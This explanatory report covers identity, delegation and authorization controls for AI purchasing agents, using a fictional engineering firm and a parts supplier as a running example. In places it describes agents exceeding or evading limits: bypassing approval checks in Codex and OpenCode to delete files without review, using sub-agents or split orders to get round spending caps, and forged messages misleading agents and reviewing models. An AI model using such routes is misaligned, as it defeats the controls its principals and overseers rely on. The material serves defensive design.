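Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that even good access controls leave a legal gap. A company's controls can fix which resources an agent reaches, but they do not establish under whose authority it acts or whether anyone validly gave that authority. To fill the gap, they propose an architecture in which companies register AI systems as legal objects tied to identified people or firms. Marlow can accept that the gap exists without adopting this architecture, since a dated record that names Ana as the person who gave the authority already supplies much of what is missing. Loose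 settings also carry a legal risk, because if a court treats permission toggles as evidence of express authority, as Frankfurt Kurnit suggests it might, a permission that Marlow left on by accident could look like one it meant to give.

### A token that names two parties

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, gives a workable rule for logins in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent always gets its own identity. If it does a job for the business, that identity is enough, and its permissions are limited to what the job needs. If it does a task for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. Marlow's agent uses only its own identity when it restocks standard filters every Monday, but its requests also carry Ben's identity when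 it buys seals because he asked. Ana can approve payments of £50,000, but the agent's limit is still £5,000 when it acts for her.

The usual technology for this is OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program use a service on someone's behalf without having their password. Instead, the program presents a token, a short record that an authorization server issues and usually signs. At Marlow, the authorization server is part of the staff login system. A separate purchasing service, written in ordinary code, receives the agent's tokens and places the orders.

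Marlow first registers the agent in the login system under its own name. The agent's server proves that name with a cryptographic key, so nobody can pose as the agent just by typing "purchasing agent". One existing standard for this is SPIFFE, under which running software receives short-lived identity documents.

Ben then asks for the forty seals that Corvo has quoted at £3,200. The agent's server sends the authorization server two tokens, one identifying Ben and one identifying the agent. The internet standard RFC 8693 defines this process, called token exchange. The authorization server checks that this agent may act for Ben and returns a new token, whose "subject" field names Ben and whose "actor" field names the agent. The standard calls this delegation. It also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Ben and does not show the purchasing service that an AI system is involved.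 Marlow should not issue impersonation tokens to its agent.

The new token also needs to describe what it permits. Older OAuth permissions are short labels such as "orders:write", which wouldn't limit what is ordered or how much is spent. A later standard, RFC 9396, defines rich authorization requests, in which a program requests a permission using structured fields. For the seals, the fields could be the type "purchase order", the action "create", the number of Corvo's quote, and a maximum of £3,200. The authorization server compares the request with Ana's grant and writes the approved fields into the token, along with an expiry time a few minutes away. RFC 9396 provides the format but leaves the meaning of most fields to whoever designs the service, so someone at Marlow still has to write the code that checks £3,200 against £5,000.

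The purchasing service reads the token, confirms both names and the amount, and places the order through Marlow's account on Corvo's website. Corvo sees only an order from that account, not the token or the checks, so proving the agent's authority to Corvo requires another method.

An agent may also act for several people within a single task, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out. If Marlow's agent combines Ben's seals with gaskets that Ana wanted, it should obtain two tokens, one for each person. Otherwise the whole order will be logged as Ben's.

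The password for Corvo's website stays in the purchasing service, and the agent never sees it. Thakker recommends this kind of proxy for services that accept only fixed passwords or keys, but he warns that a proxy that adds the password to any request it receives is itself a confused deputy. Because the proxy concentrates the agent's authority in one place, it needs its own list of permitted destinations and must check each agent separately. Tokens can leak too. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, notes that developers often leave tokens in configuration files and logs, and that anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. Proof of possession reduces that risk by tying the token to a key that the rightful holder must also use.

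None of this helps much when an agent is deceived but stays inside its grant. If a forged message persuades Marlow's agent that Ben wants £4,900 of the wrong bearings, the agent can request a token for them and will probably get it. The tokens still limit the size of the mistake and record who was involved.

### Sub-agents

Marlow's agent can start other agents to help it, such as one that orders low-value consumables while the main agent negotiates over a pump. In agency law, section 3.15 of the Restatement lets a human agent appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. Marlow's sub-agents are not subagents in the legal sense, but the same principle applies, and Ana's record lets the agent delegate only orders of up to £1,000 each.

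An agent should never pass on more authority than it has. A sub-agent's spending limit should be the lowest set anywhere above it in the chain, its authority should expire on the earliest date set there, and it should use only suppliers that appear in every grant. Otherwise, an agent could easily evade any limit by starting a sub-agent with more authority. For example, an agent that may not order a £7,000 compressor could start a sub-agent to order it.

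Token exchange can record the chain. When the sub-agent obtains its own token, the actor field names the sub-agent, and a nested field inside it names the main agent. But RFC 8693 treats the nested names as information only and tells services to base access decisions on the current actor and the token's main fields. It suggests limiting what exchanged tokens cover and how long they last, but it does not require each new token to be narrower than the last, so Marlow has to configure its authorization server to enforce that.

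The difficulty grows when the chain crosses several systems. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from the access-control vendor Permit.io, describes one agent calling a second, which calls an outside service. The service often receives the second agent's credentials but not the limits the original user set. Permit.io sells products for this problem, but the description is plausible, and NIST points to a draft standard, Transaction Tokens, designed to carry those limits through the whole chain.

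Giving each agent a smaller limit per order does not necessarily reduce the total they can spend. Twelve sub-agents, each with a £1,000 limit per order, could together commit Marlow to £12,000 in a minute without any of them exceeding its grant. The seven-day rule helps only if somebody adds up the orders. The purchasing service should do this because it is the only place that every order passes through.

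### NIST's ten tenets

The NCCoE's February paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles based on those responses in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The principles are guidance rather than law.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes principles that together treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should get involved when the stakes rise. What the agent is permitted to do should be kept separate from what it decides to try, and a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter should log its actions.

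Marlow's arrangement already does much of this. The agent has its own login, its tokens last only minutes, and Ana decides on larger orders. But the purchasing service should write the order log, because a log that the agent writes and can later edit is only the agent's account of its own conduct.

Deployers probably neglect the separation of permissions from decisions more than any other principle, because it is so easy to type "never spend more than £5,000" into the agent's instructions. That instruction will usually work, but it depends on how the model interprets text, and a cleverly written message from outside could lead the model to ignore it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises companies to enforce security through fixed controls outside the model's reasoning. The written instruction is still worth including, because an agent that has been told its limit wastes less time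 preparing orders that the purchasing service will reject.

NIST presents the tenets as a set. Stopping a confused deputy, for instance, takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions (the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer). Marlow could give its agent a perfect identity and still lose money to the forged e-mail if that identity had permission to edit bank details.

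NIST also acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and its August post describes some of the gaps. Companies have little control over the agents that consumers bring to their websites, and work on credentials that tie such an agent to its user is at an early stage. There may be no standards for how often an agent should ask a person for approval. The NCCoE plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order of September 2026.

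### How many parties must act together

A firm can follow all this advice and still be wrong about what its agent can do, because limiting one route to an outcome may leave another open. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to measure what an agent can do. The method starts with a fixed list of outcomes that matter, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, it identifies which groups of participants could bring it about. A participant is any person or AI system with its own permissions. The paper calls participants "principals", a third sense of the word that has nothing to do with whom anyone represents.

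The central idea is the *minimal sufficient coalition*, a group that can bring about an outcome but could not if any member dropped out. In the paper's example, a bank compensates a client. If the case handler cannot make payments, no such coalition exists. If she can pay directly, she is a coalition of one. If she can only request a payment and a reviewer must approve it, she and the reviewer form the coalition.

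Three measures follow from these coalitions:

- *System Authority* is the share of the listed outcomes that some coalition can bring about.
- *Authority Separation* is the average size of the smallest coalition, taken over the outcomes that are possible. A value of 1 means that one participant can do everything alone.
- *Principal Authority* measures one participant's power. The participant scores 1 for each outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 where its smallest coalition has two members, 1/3 where it has three, and 0 where it cannot help. The measure is the average score over the whole list.

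Chen and colleagues applied these measures to three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode) in 13 configurations and across 599 outcomes. The table gives some of the results.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a person or a model approves | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
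| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 |

Full Access adds only two outcomes to the 597 that Codex can already bring about, but it removes the need for a reviewer. In the approval modes, Codex can bring about 318 outcomes alone and needs a reviewer's agreement for the other 279, so an outcome requires (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467 parties on average. Codex's Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764 in those modes and rises to 1 in Full Access.

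OpenCode's Plan mode is more worrying because users would expect a mode with that name to be restricted. Its main agent cannot use the ordinary file-editing tool, but it can still run commands that change files and delegate to other agents that have the editing tool. Plan and Build therefore allow the same 537 outcomes, each of which a single participant can bring about. A delegation chain should prevent permissions from widening in this way. Gemini's Plan mode removes access to the command line, and its possible outcomes fall from 552 to 76.

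Adding agents did not by itself add checks. In Codex, each assistant that the main one starts has the same score as the main one, so each is another holder of the same power. Chen and colleagues call this *replication*, and contrast it with *separation*, in which a new participant must also agree. Gemini's model review is an example of separation, because a second AI model must approve nearly every action. In Yolo mode, this review cuts the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

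The researchers also found ways to get commands past the approval checks in Codex and OpenCode. In Codex, this let the agent delete files in its own workspace without review. A sandbox, which limits what any running command can reach, still stopped it from deleting files outside the workspace. OpenCode doesn't sandbox its commands, so its agent could delete those files without review too. The researchers reported the problems privately to both projects on 25 September and do not claim that either has confirmed them.

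Marlow can use the same method without formulas. It can examine the outcome "Marlow commits £7,000 to Corvo for one job", which Ana believes requires both her and the agent. If the agent can split the order, or pay with a company card saved in its browser, the smallest coalition is the agent alone, and Ana can't prevent the commitment by reading her approval screen carefully.

The results show what is possible in particular versions of these products, but not how often it happens. The averages weight all outcomes equally, regardless of severity. If the researchers missed a route, the true separation is lower than they report. They also count a reviewer as a full participant whether or not the reviewer pays attention. This matters a great deal for Marlow, since Ana is the reviewer.

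### How often the agent should ask

Ana could give the agent almost no authority and approve each order herself. This would suit the first weeks, when she doesn't yet know what the agent gets wrong, and any action that can't be reversed. But if the agent places forty orders a week and thirty-nine are fine, she will soon approve them without reading. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it to an attack in which criminals send a victim repeated login prompts until he approves one to make them stop. An agent that keeps asking for approval trains its user in the same habit. Chen and colleagues note that people accept most of the permission prompts that coding agents show them. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so their approvals do not prove carelessness, but they give little reason to assume that a person who clicks "approve" has checked the request.

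Frequent approval requests can even make matters worse for Marlow, because the log will show that Ana agreed to the bad order. She will struggle to explain that she approved it between two meetings.

A broad grant avoids the interruptions but leaves Marlow more exposed. NIST warns that agents with broad access may try unexpected routes to a goal and can delete whole datasets along the way. A person with the same access might do that too, but more slowly, so colleagues would have time to notice. A broader grant also lets a successful forger take more.

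A model could do the reviewing instead. Boredom wouldn't affect its reviews, and Gemini's results show that a reviewing model can be a necessary participant in almost every action. But a message that deceives the purchasing agent may also deceive the reviewing model, especially if both read the same text. The reviewer also needs limits, because in the Codex mode where a model gives the approvals, that model could bring about 134 of the 599 outcomes by itself. A reviewing model at Marlow should have no login to the purchasing service.

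A grant can limit what an agent may do and still let it work with few interruptions, so the choice between narrow and broad is partly a false one. The purchasing service automatically rejects orders from any supplier except Corvo and any unapproved order above £5,000. Within those limits, the agent buys seals and filters without asking. Ana then gets perhaps two or three requests a week, few enough to read. Thakker recommends a similar split for agents that change a company's computer systems, where an agent may propose a change, but applying it needs a separate permission and the same review as a person's change.

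For a larger job, Ana could approve a plan in advance, which NIST calls a "flight plan". Ben's pump overhaul might need nine orders over a month, worth £11,000 in total. Ana would approve the list of parts, the total and the end date once, and the agent would come back to her only if an order fell outside them. The authorization server has to hold the plan and check orders against it, because if only the agent has a record of what Ana approved, she is relying on the agent's summary.

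The request on Ana's screen should show the supplier, the full price, what Ben asked for and why the order needs her approval. It should never ask for her password, since an agent that has it can impersonate her, and the purchasing service would again be checking only one name. Marlow can find out whether she still checks orders before approving them by occasionally sending her a test order that she should refuse.

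## Showing an outside party whom the agent represents

Marlow's tokens and spending checks run inside Marlow, where Corvo can't see them. Suppose a message reaches Corvo's ordering system from a program that calls itself "Marlow purchasing agent" and wants forty seals for £3,200. If Corvo ships the seals and Marlow then denies ordering them, Corvo will have to chase somebody for the money. It needs to establish four things first, in this order:

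1. The sender is an AI agent.
2. A known person or company stands behind the agent.
3. Whoever stands behind it may act for Marlow.
4. The order falls within what Marlow has allowed the agent to do.

Each step relies on the ones before it. Proof that Ana may buy for Marlow doesn't help Corvo if the order came from somebody else's program. Careful checks also help Corvo if Marlow later disputes the order, because the law gives weight to what an outsider reasonably believed.

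### How far existing digital identity gets

On 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated existing identity systems against a similar list for government services that deal with agents. According to Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU*, she rated the systems strong at using a national ID to authenticate the person who approves an action, and partial at establishing whom the agent acts for. They are weak at proving that someone may represent a company, which often rests on administrative records alone. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

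The ratings fall as the questions get closer to what Corvo most needs to know. Corvo is also worse placed than a government, because its order page can't rely on a national ID system. But Corvo has supplied Marlow for years and has Ana's phone number.

Eichholtzer also listed what every grant should record. Ana's record has most of it, including the permitted acts, their limits and whether the agent may delegate. It does not state whether Ana can give this authority alone or needs a second director to sign, which Corvo would want to know.

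An outsider can check a grant in three ways. The first is to keep its own record of the authorisation, which Corvo could do today. Someone at Corvo would phone Ana on the number already in the customer file, ask her to confirm the arrangement in writing, and store her letter with the agent's cryptographic key. This costs almost nothing, but the record goes out of date if Ana narrows the grant and forgets to tell Corvo.

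Corvo can instead query an authoritative source each time. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations service lets online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation. The answer is current, but Corvo cannot get one when the source is down. In Biometric Update's *Indicio*, the credential vendor Indicio adds that whoever runs a central list sees every transaction and can charge for each check.

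Corvo can also accept a verifiable credential, which is portable evidence with a digital signature. Eichholtzer compares it to a sealed letter of authority that the recipient can check offline. A recipient who checks offline will not learn that Ana withdrew the authority an hour ago, so these credentials need short lifetimes or a separate status check.

For a regular customer like Marlow, Corvo's own record is probably enough. The newer instruments are more useful when an agent comes from a firm Corvo has never heard of.

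### Identifying the agent and its operator

Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a short piece of text in its web requests. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* compares this to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door.

A digital signature is harder to fake. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, that is developing a way for automated programs to authenticate themselves to websites. The agent's operator publishes one key and keeps a matching private key, which the agent uses to sign its requests. A website can check the signature against the published key to confirm that the request came from a holder of the private key.

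Corvo can use a signature to confirm that a sender is a known agent, but it cannot infer from a missing signature that the sender is human. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that John Fiske, who chairs a risk group at the Kantara Initiative, an identity organisation, counts agents that pose as people among the biggest dangers.

Corvo also cannot tell from the operator's signature which running copy sent the order. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance, which it defines roughly as one chat session with one user. The ID has an identifier, such as a system code followed by an instance code, and attributes, which might include the developer's description of the system, a list of past incidents, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. If one of Marlow's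 sub-agents ordered the seals, Corvo could follow the link back to the main agent.

Chan and colleagues argue that a recipient can trust such an ID only if it arrives unaltered, was written by its claimed author, belongs to the instance presenting it, and comes from an author the recipient trusts. An attacker could violate the first three conditions by changing the ID in transit, forging one in the author's name, or attaching a genuine ID to another agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and signatures protect against forgery. The author can stop an attacker from reusing a genuine ID by binding it cryptographically to the agent's output.

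Whether to trust an ID's author is not a technical question, and a genuine ID can still contain mistakes. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system. An ID's holder might also lend it to someone else. The paper therefore recommends only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents spend large sums or contact people. Under its proposal, agents without IDs could still use services.

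With an ID, Corvo could report a malfunctioning agent to the company that runs it, and the company could shut the agent down. But the attributes describe the agent and its history, and Corvo also needs to know who will pay. The internet company Cloudflare illustrates this problem with Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. A shop cannot prove which client authorised a disputed purchase, because it dealt only with Ezra. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three clients.

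Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity published a framework for this problem on 5 November. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes four tiers of user identification that a website could require. At the lowest tier, the site gets no information about the user. A "session" identifier links the requests from one agent instance, and an "account" identifier follows the same user across visits. For high-risk actions, the site may require a "unique" identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or Tools for Humanity's World ID. Tools for Humanity therefore has a commercial interest in how often sites ask for that tier. An account identifier would be enough for Corvo, which only needs to recognise the same customer each time.

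### Connecting the person to the company

Many businesses treat a login as enough proof of authority. In a webinar, Indicio gave the example of Sarah, who lets her household's AI assistant use her frequent-flyer account to watch fares. One night it spends 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or a thief may have taken over the account, but the airline can see only that someone redeemed the miles.

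Airlines have responded to this risk differently. United said on 11 November that it would block unauthorised third-party agents, while Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible. A milder option is to vary what an agent can do after signing in. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes the Personal Agent Protocol, under which an agent can start as a guest and the customer can then grant it permission to read the account or to change it. Payments might be added later.

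For companies, the most direct proposal is the verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI). An ordinary legal entity identifier is a 20-character code that identifies one organisation, and financial regulators already use it to identify the parties to trades. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the codes, has developed the vLEI as a version that works as a signed credential. GLEIF vouches for an issuer, the issuer vouches for Marlow, and Marlow vouches that Ana is its finance director. Corvo could check each signature without phoning anyone.

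This addresses the step that the World Bank rates as weak. Corvo must still decide whether a finance director may let software spend £5,000 an order, unless Marlow states that in a further credential. Marlow would also have to obtain the identifier, and a small engineering firm may see little reason to pay to reassure its suppliers.

Similar credentials are reaching the market for consumer purchases. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* reports that the Japanese company Dai Nippon Printing has begun offering credentials that let a shop check whom an agent represents and what authority it has. Europe is at an earlier stage. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* covers a proposal to build agent identities on the EU's digital identity wallets.

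### One order through a signed mandate

Payment mandates come closest to letting an outside party check a specific order. The best-known version is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which software signs a record of what a user authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for the money. Each has two stages. An open mandate sets the user's constraints before the agent chooses anything, and a closed mandate authorises one final purchase.

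Suppose Corvo wants payment by company card for the forty seals, and Ana plays the part of the user. The order would go roughly as follows:

1. Ana signs open mandates that let the agent buy parts from Corvo for up to £5,000 an order until 31 March 2027. They also identify the key with which the agent will sign.
2. The agent selects forty seals. Corvo's system returns the items, the price of £3,200 and the delivery terms, with Corvo's own signature on them.
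3. The agent's software compares these terms with Ana's constraints and signs a closed Checkout Mandate. It also signs a closed Payment Mandate for £3,200.
4. Corvo checks the signatures, the price and the dates on the checkout side. The companies that handle the payment check the Payment Mandate.
5. Each mandate gets a receipt, and the parties keep the whole set as evidence in case of a dispute.

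The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that can carry these mandates, requires the Checkout Mandate to contain all of the seller's signed terms. According to UCP, the signature on the buyer's side therefore covers the seller's signature too. Neither side can later change the price without invalidating a signature.

| False claim or error | Would Corvo's checks expose it? |
|---|---|
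| A stranger's program orders seals in Marlow's name | Yes, if Corvo already knows which key is Ana's |
| Someone changes forty seals to four hundred after Corvo signs the terms | Yes, because Corvo's signature no longer matches |
| Marlow later claims that the agreed price was £2,900 | Yes, because its agent signed terms at £3,200 |
| The agent orders a £7,000 compressor | Yes, if Corvo compares the price with the open mandate |
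| The agent orders the compressor as two parts at £3,500 each | Probably not, because each order is within the limit and Corvo doesn't know they are for one job |
| Ana withdrew the mandate yesterday | Only if Corvo checks its current status |
| Ana was never entitled to buy for Marlow | No, because her signature does not prove her position in the company |
| A forged message convinced the agent that Ben wanted the seals | No, because the agent really did place the order |
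| The agent adds that Marlow's largest client guarantees the bill | No, because the sentence is outside the signed terms |

As the stranger's program shows, the main weakness is that anyone can create a key, label it "Ana, finance director, Marlow" and sign a valid mandate with it. Corvo has to learn which key is really Ana's from another source, such as a phone call or a vLEI. A mandate therefore passes authority from Ana to the agent, but it doesn't prove that she had that authority.

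A genuine key also doesn't prove that Ana approved the mandate herself. Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov says a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) cannot show whether a person or her agent gave the approval. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov has released open-source software that ties an approval to a check of a live face. This would help if the agent could access Ana's passkey, but iProov has a commercial interest in such checks, and Ana might still approve the mandate without reading it.

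An order can also satisfy every written constraint and still be a bad one. A law-firm alert on Mondaq describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets the traveller's specifications but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that she never authorised a ticket she couldn't use, and the signed record would not settle the dispute.

AP2 is still changing. The payments company Eco dates version 0.2.0 to April 2026 and says the launch coalition had sixty organisations. The vendor FARIGATE says that the earlier version had separate Intent, Cart and Payment mandates, and that AP2 has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Endorsements and published code do not show how many shops accept mandates, so Corvo would be unwise to refuse every order that lacks one.

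### Registered agents on the card networks

The card networks first place requirements on the company that provides the agent. Visa requires any platform that lets users buy through AI agents to register with it, according to the alert on Mondaq. The platform must authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Corvo may never see those records, but it can take some comfort in knowing that a registered company must keep them or risk fines.

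Registration does not prove that a particular order was within the user's instructions. The alert notes that a platform can follow the network's rules and still face a claim that its agent exceeded its authority. Card rules also cover only card payments, so they would not apply if Marlow bought the seals on thirty days' credit.

Each network has its own scheme, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, and a supplier will not want to integrate with all of them. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes a joint "Know Your Agent" framework that would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. The networks would still each decide whom to admit.

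The clearest figures on adoption come from Ant International, whose Agentic Mobile Protocol gives each agent a digital identity and a trust rating. Ten digital wallets, including Alipay and GCash, are integrating the protocol, and seven companies that process payments for merchants are taking part, according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*. The company announced these figures itself, and they count partners rather than purchases.

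Sellers, banks and card networks do not routinely share what a customer told an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, is developing a framework for sharing these instructions (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). It invited comments until 30 September and describes a specification only as a possible next step (announcement quoted in Biometric Update, *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*).

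### Standards work at the ITU and the IETF

With so many schemes in development, Corvo could have to support a different one for each customer. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, wants to prevent this kind of fragmentation. In July 2026 it launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, known as FG-TIDA, with the backing of 54 governments. The group's co-chair, Debora Comparin, wants to avoid repeating the problems of human digital identity, which still works poorly across borders after years of effort.

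The focus group cannot issue binding standards, but it passes its reports to the ITU's security study group or to other bodies, which may turn them into standards. The group scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November in Paris and has asked governments for one-page descriptions of public services that agents might use. The World Bank advises governments to start now by taking one transaction through every stage, from granting authority to withdrawing it, and Marlow and Corvo could do the same with a £50 order.

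The IETF is working on narrower technical questions. Its OAuth group, which maintains the token standards that Marlow uses internally, spent the autumn discussing whether old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. The proposals vary in maturity, and Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a proposal does not become a standard just because the group discusses it.

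At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that participants discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. People have often been vague about this distinction, which affects what Corvo needs to know when Marlow's agent starts a sub-agent.

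Another session at the meeting, AUDIT, was a "birds of a feather" session on tracing what agents do under delegated authority. The IETF uses such sessions to judge whether there is enough interest and agreement to form a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for the scope and charter of a possible group, so Corvo is unlikely to get a finished standard from it soon.

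### The privacy cost of identification

Every instrument described so far gives the outsider more information about whoever sent the agent. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits her medical condition, stays under a set price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. If she had browsed the airlines' websites herself, they would have learned little more than that she visited. Her instructions to the agent reveal her purpose and her limits. If the agent shows the same identifier to every service, someone could also link the flight to her other errands.

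Chan and colleagues identified related risks in their proposal for agent IDs. An ID need not name the user, but timestamps and incident reports might reveal who the user is. A company's list of which ID belongs to which customer could leak, or a government could demand it. Advertisers could track a long-running agent by its ID and try to influence what it buys.

Marlow also has a commercial reason to be careful. A mandate for up to £5,000 would show Corvo's agent how much Corvo can charge before Ana has to approve the order, which would help the agent get Corvo a good price.

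In reply to the privacy objection, Flanagan says that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who gave it. AP2's mandates use a credential format that supports this through selective disclosure. The issuer combines each field with a random value, computes a short fingerprint of the result, and signs the list of fingerprints. The agent later reveals only the fields the recipient needs, along with their random values. The recipient recomputes those fingerprints and checks that they appear in the signed list. Corvo could then confirm that Marlow lets the agent order parts, but would not learn that Ben asked for them.

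Basic selective disclosure either reveals a field or hides it, so Corvo could not check £3,200 against a hidden limit. Marlow's purchasing service could instead sign a credential for this order alone, confirming that Marlow authorises the agent to buy these forty seals for £3,200. Corvo would then know that the order was authorised without learning about the £5,000 limit. Marlow would keep Ben's name in its own log in case of a dispute. Using a new credential for each order would also prevent suppliers from linking Marlow's purchases by comparing signatures, although they could still do so by Marlow's name.

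The reply works better for Ben than for Flanagan's traveller, because Ben's employer stands between him and Corvo, while the traveller is buying for herself. The airline needs her name before she can board, but not to quote a fare, and it never needs to know about the interview. She gains more from services that ask only for what each step requires. Some services may be reluctant to do this, since an agent that compares prices without seeing an advertisement threatens their revenue.

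## Handling conflicting instructions from several users

Corvo needs to know only that an order comes from Marlow, but Ana and Ben, who both work there, may want different orders. On Tuesday morning, Ben asks the agent to get forty seals by Wednesday, which means paying Corvo £90 for express delivery. An hour later, Ana writes in the same chat that the firm should use standard delivery from now on, which would take until Friday. Ana is allowed to instruct the agent on money and Ben on parts, but a delivery date involves both. The £5,000 limit doesn't settle the conflict, because either order would be well below it.

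### One user role for everyone

Chat models are poorly prepared for conflicting instructions from several users because developers train them mostly on conversations with one person. The training text labels every message by role, usually with one role for standing instructions, one for the user's messages and one for the model's replies. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no separate roles for different end users in the interfaces they tested.

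Marlow's software therefore has to combine Ana's and Ben's messages in the one user role and add their names as ordinary text. The model receives them in the same form as a single message from someone who changed her mind. If the software joins them carelessly, Ben could type a line that begins "Ana:", and the model couldn't reliably tell it from one of hers.

Developers also train models as if each conversation had only one user. They first train a model to imitate a good reply to each conversation. They then usually adjust it to earn a high score from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. The score is a single number, so it can't show that a reply suits Ana and harms Ben. Yang and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule for conflicts, a model may favour whoever writes more assertively.

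### Weights and precedence

Yang and colleagues describe the agent's task as a choice among actions. In a slightly simplified form, the agent should pick the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a), where *a* belongs to the permitted set F.

Here Uᵢ(a) measures how well action *a* serves user *i*, and wᵢ is the weight assigned to that user. Two kinds of rule determine which actions are in F. Precedence rules forbid the agent from satisfying a lower-ranking user's request at the expense of a higher-ranking user's conflicting request. Access rules forbid it from revealing a user's private information to anyone the policy does not authorise.

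Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.7 and Ben 0.3. Ana slightly prefers to save the £90, but Ben's job stops if the seals arrive on Friday.

| Option | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: standard delivery, Friday | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42 |
| B: express delivery, Wednesday | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.65 |

Option B wins, although Ana has more than twice Ben's weight. Her weight would have to exceed about 0.91 for A to win. If Ana had strict precedence, A would win because she prefers it and Ben's much larger loss wouldn't count.

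Most firms would probably want B here, which favours weighting. But nobody at Marlow has measured what a Wednesday delivery is worth to Ben, and his 1.0 and Ana's 0.5 have no natural common scale. If the agent multiplied both of Ana's values by five, her preferences would not change, but A would win by 2.10 to 2.05.

Weighting can also justify actions that no firm would allow. If Ben wanted a £7,000 compressor badly enough, the agent might buy it without Ana's approval. Precedence is cruder, but Ana can predict what the agent will do, and an auditor can check that it followed the rule.

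In this model, Marlow can treat the spending limit as a hard rule that restricts F, and weigh preferences only among the orders that remain. The choice then depends largely on whether Ana's message about delivery was an instruction or a preference, and the agent may have to ask her which it was.

### Why users exaggerate

A weighted sum works only if the agent knows what each person wants, and it gives each person a reason to mislead the agent. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem using assistance games, which are mathematical models in which a robot acts for a person whose preferences it has to learn. In the version with several people, the robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, while each person tries to maximise their own. The paper calls these people principals, in the looser sense that AI researchers use.

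For a less urgent job, the agent might ask Ana and Ben to score each delivery option from 0 to 1, then pick the option with the higher total. Ana's honest scores are 0.6 for standard delivery and 0.2 for express, and Ben's are 0.3 and 0.6. Standard delivery wins by 0.9 to 0.8. If Ben reports 0 and 1 instead, express wins by 1.2 to 0.6. Ana can respond by reporting 1 and 0, which produces a tie. The agent can then tell from the scores which option each person prefers, but not how strongly.

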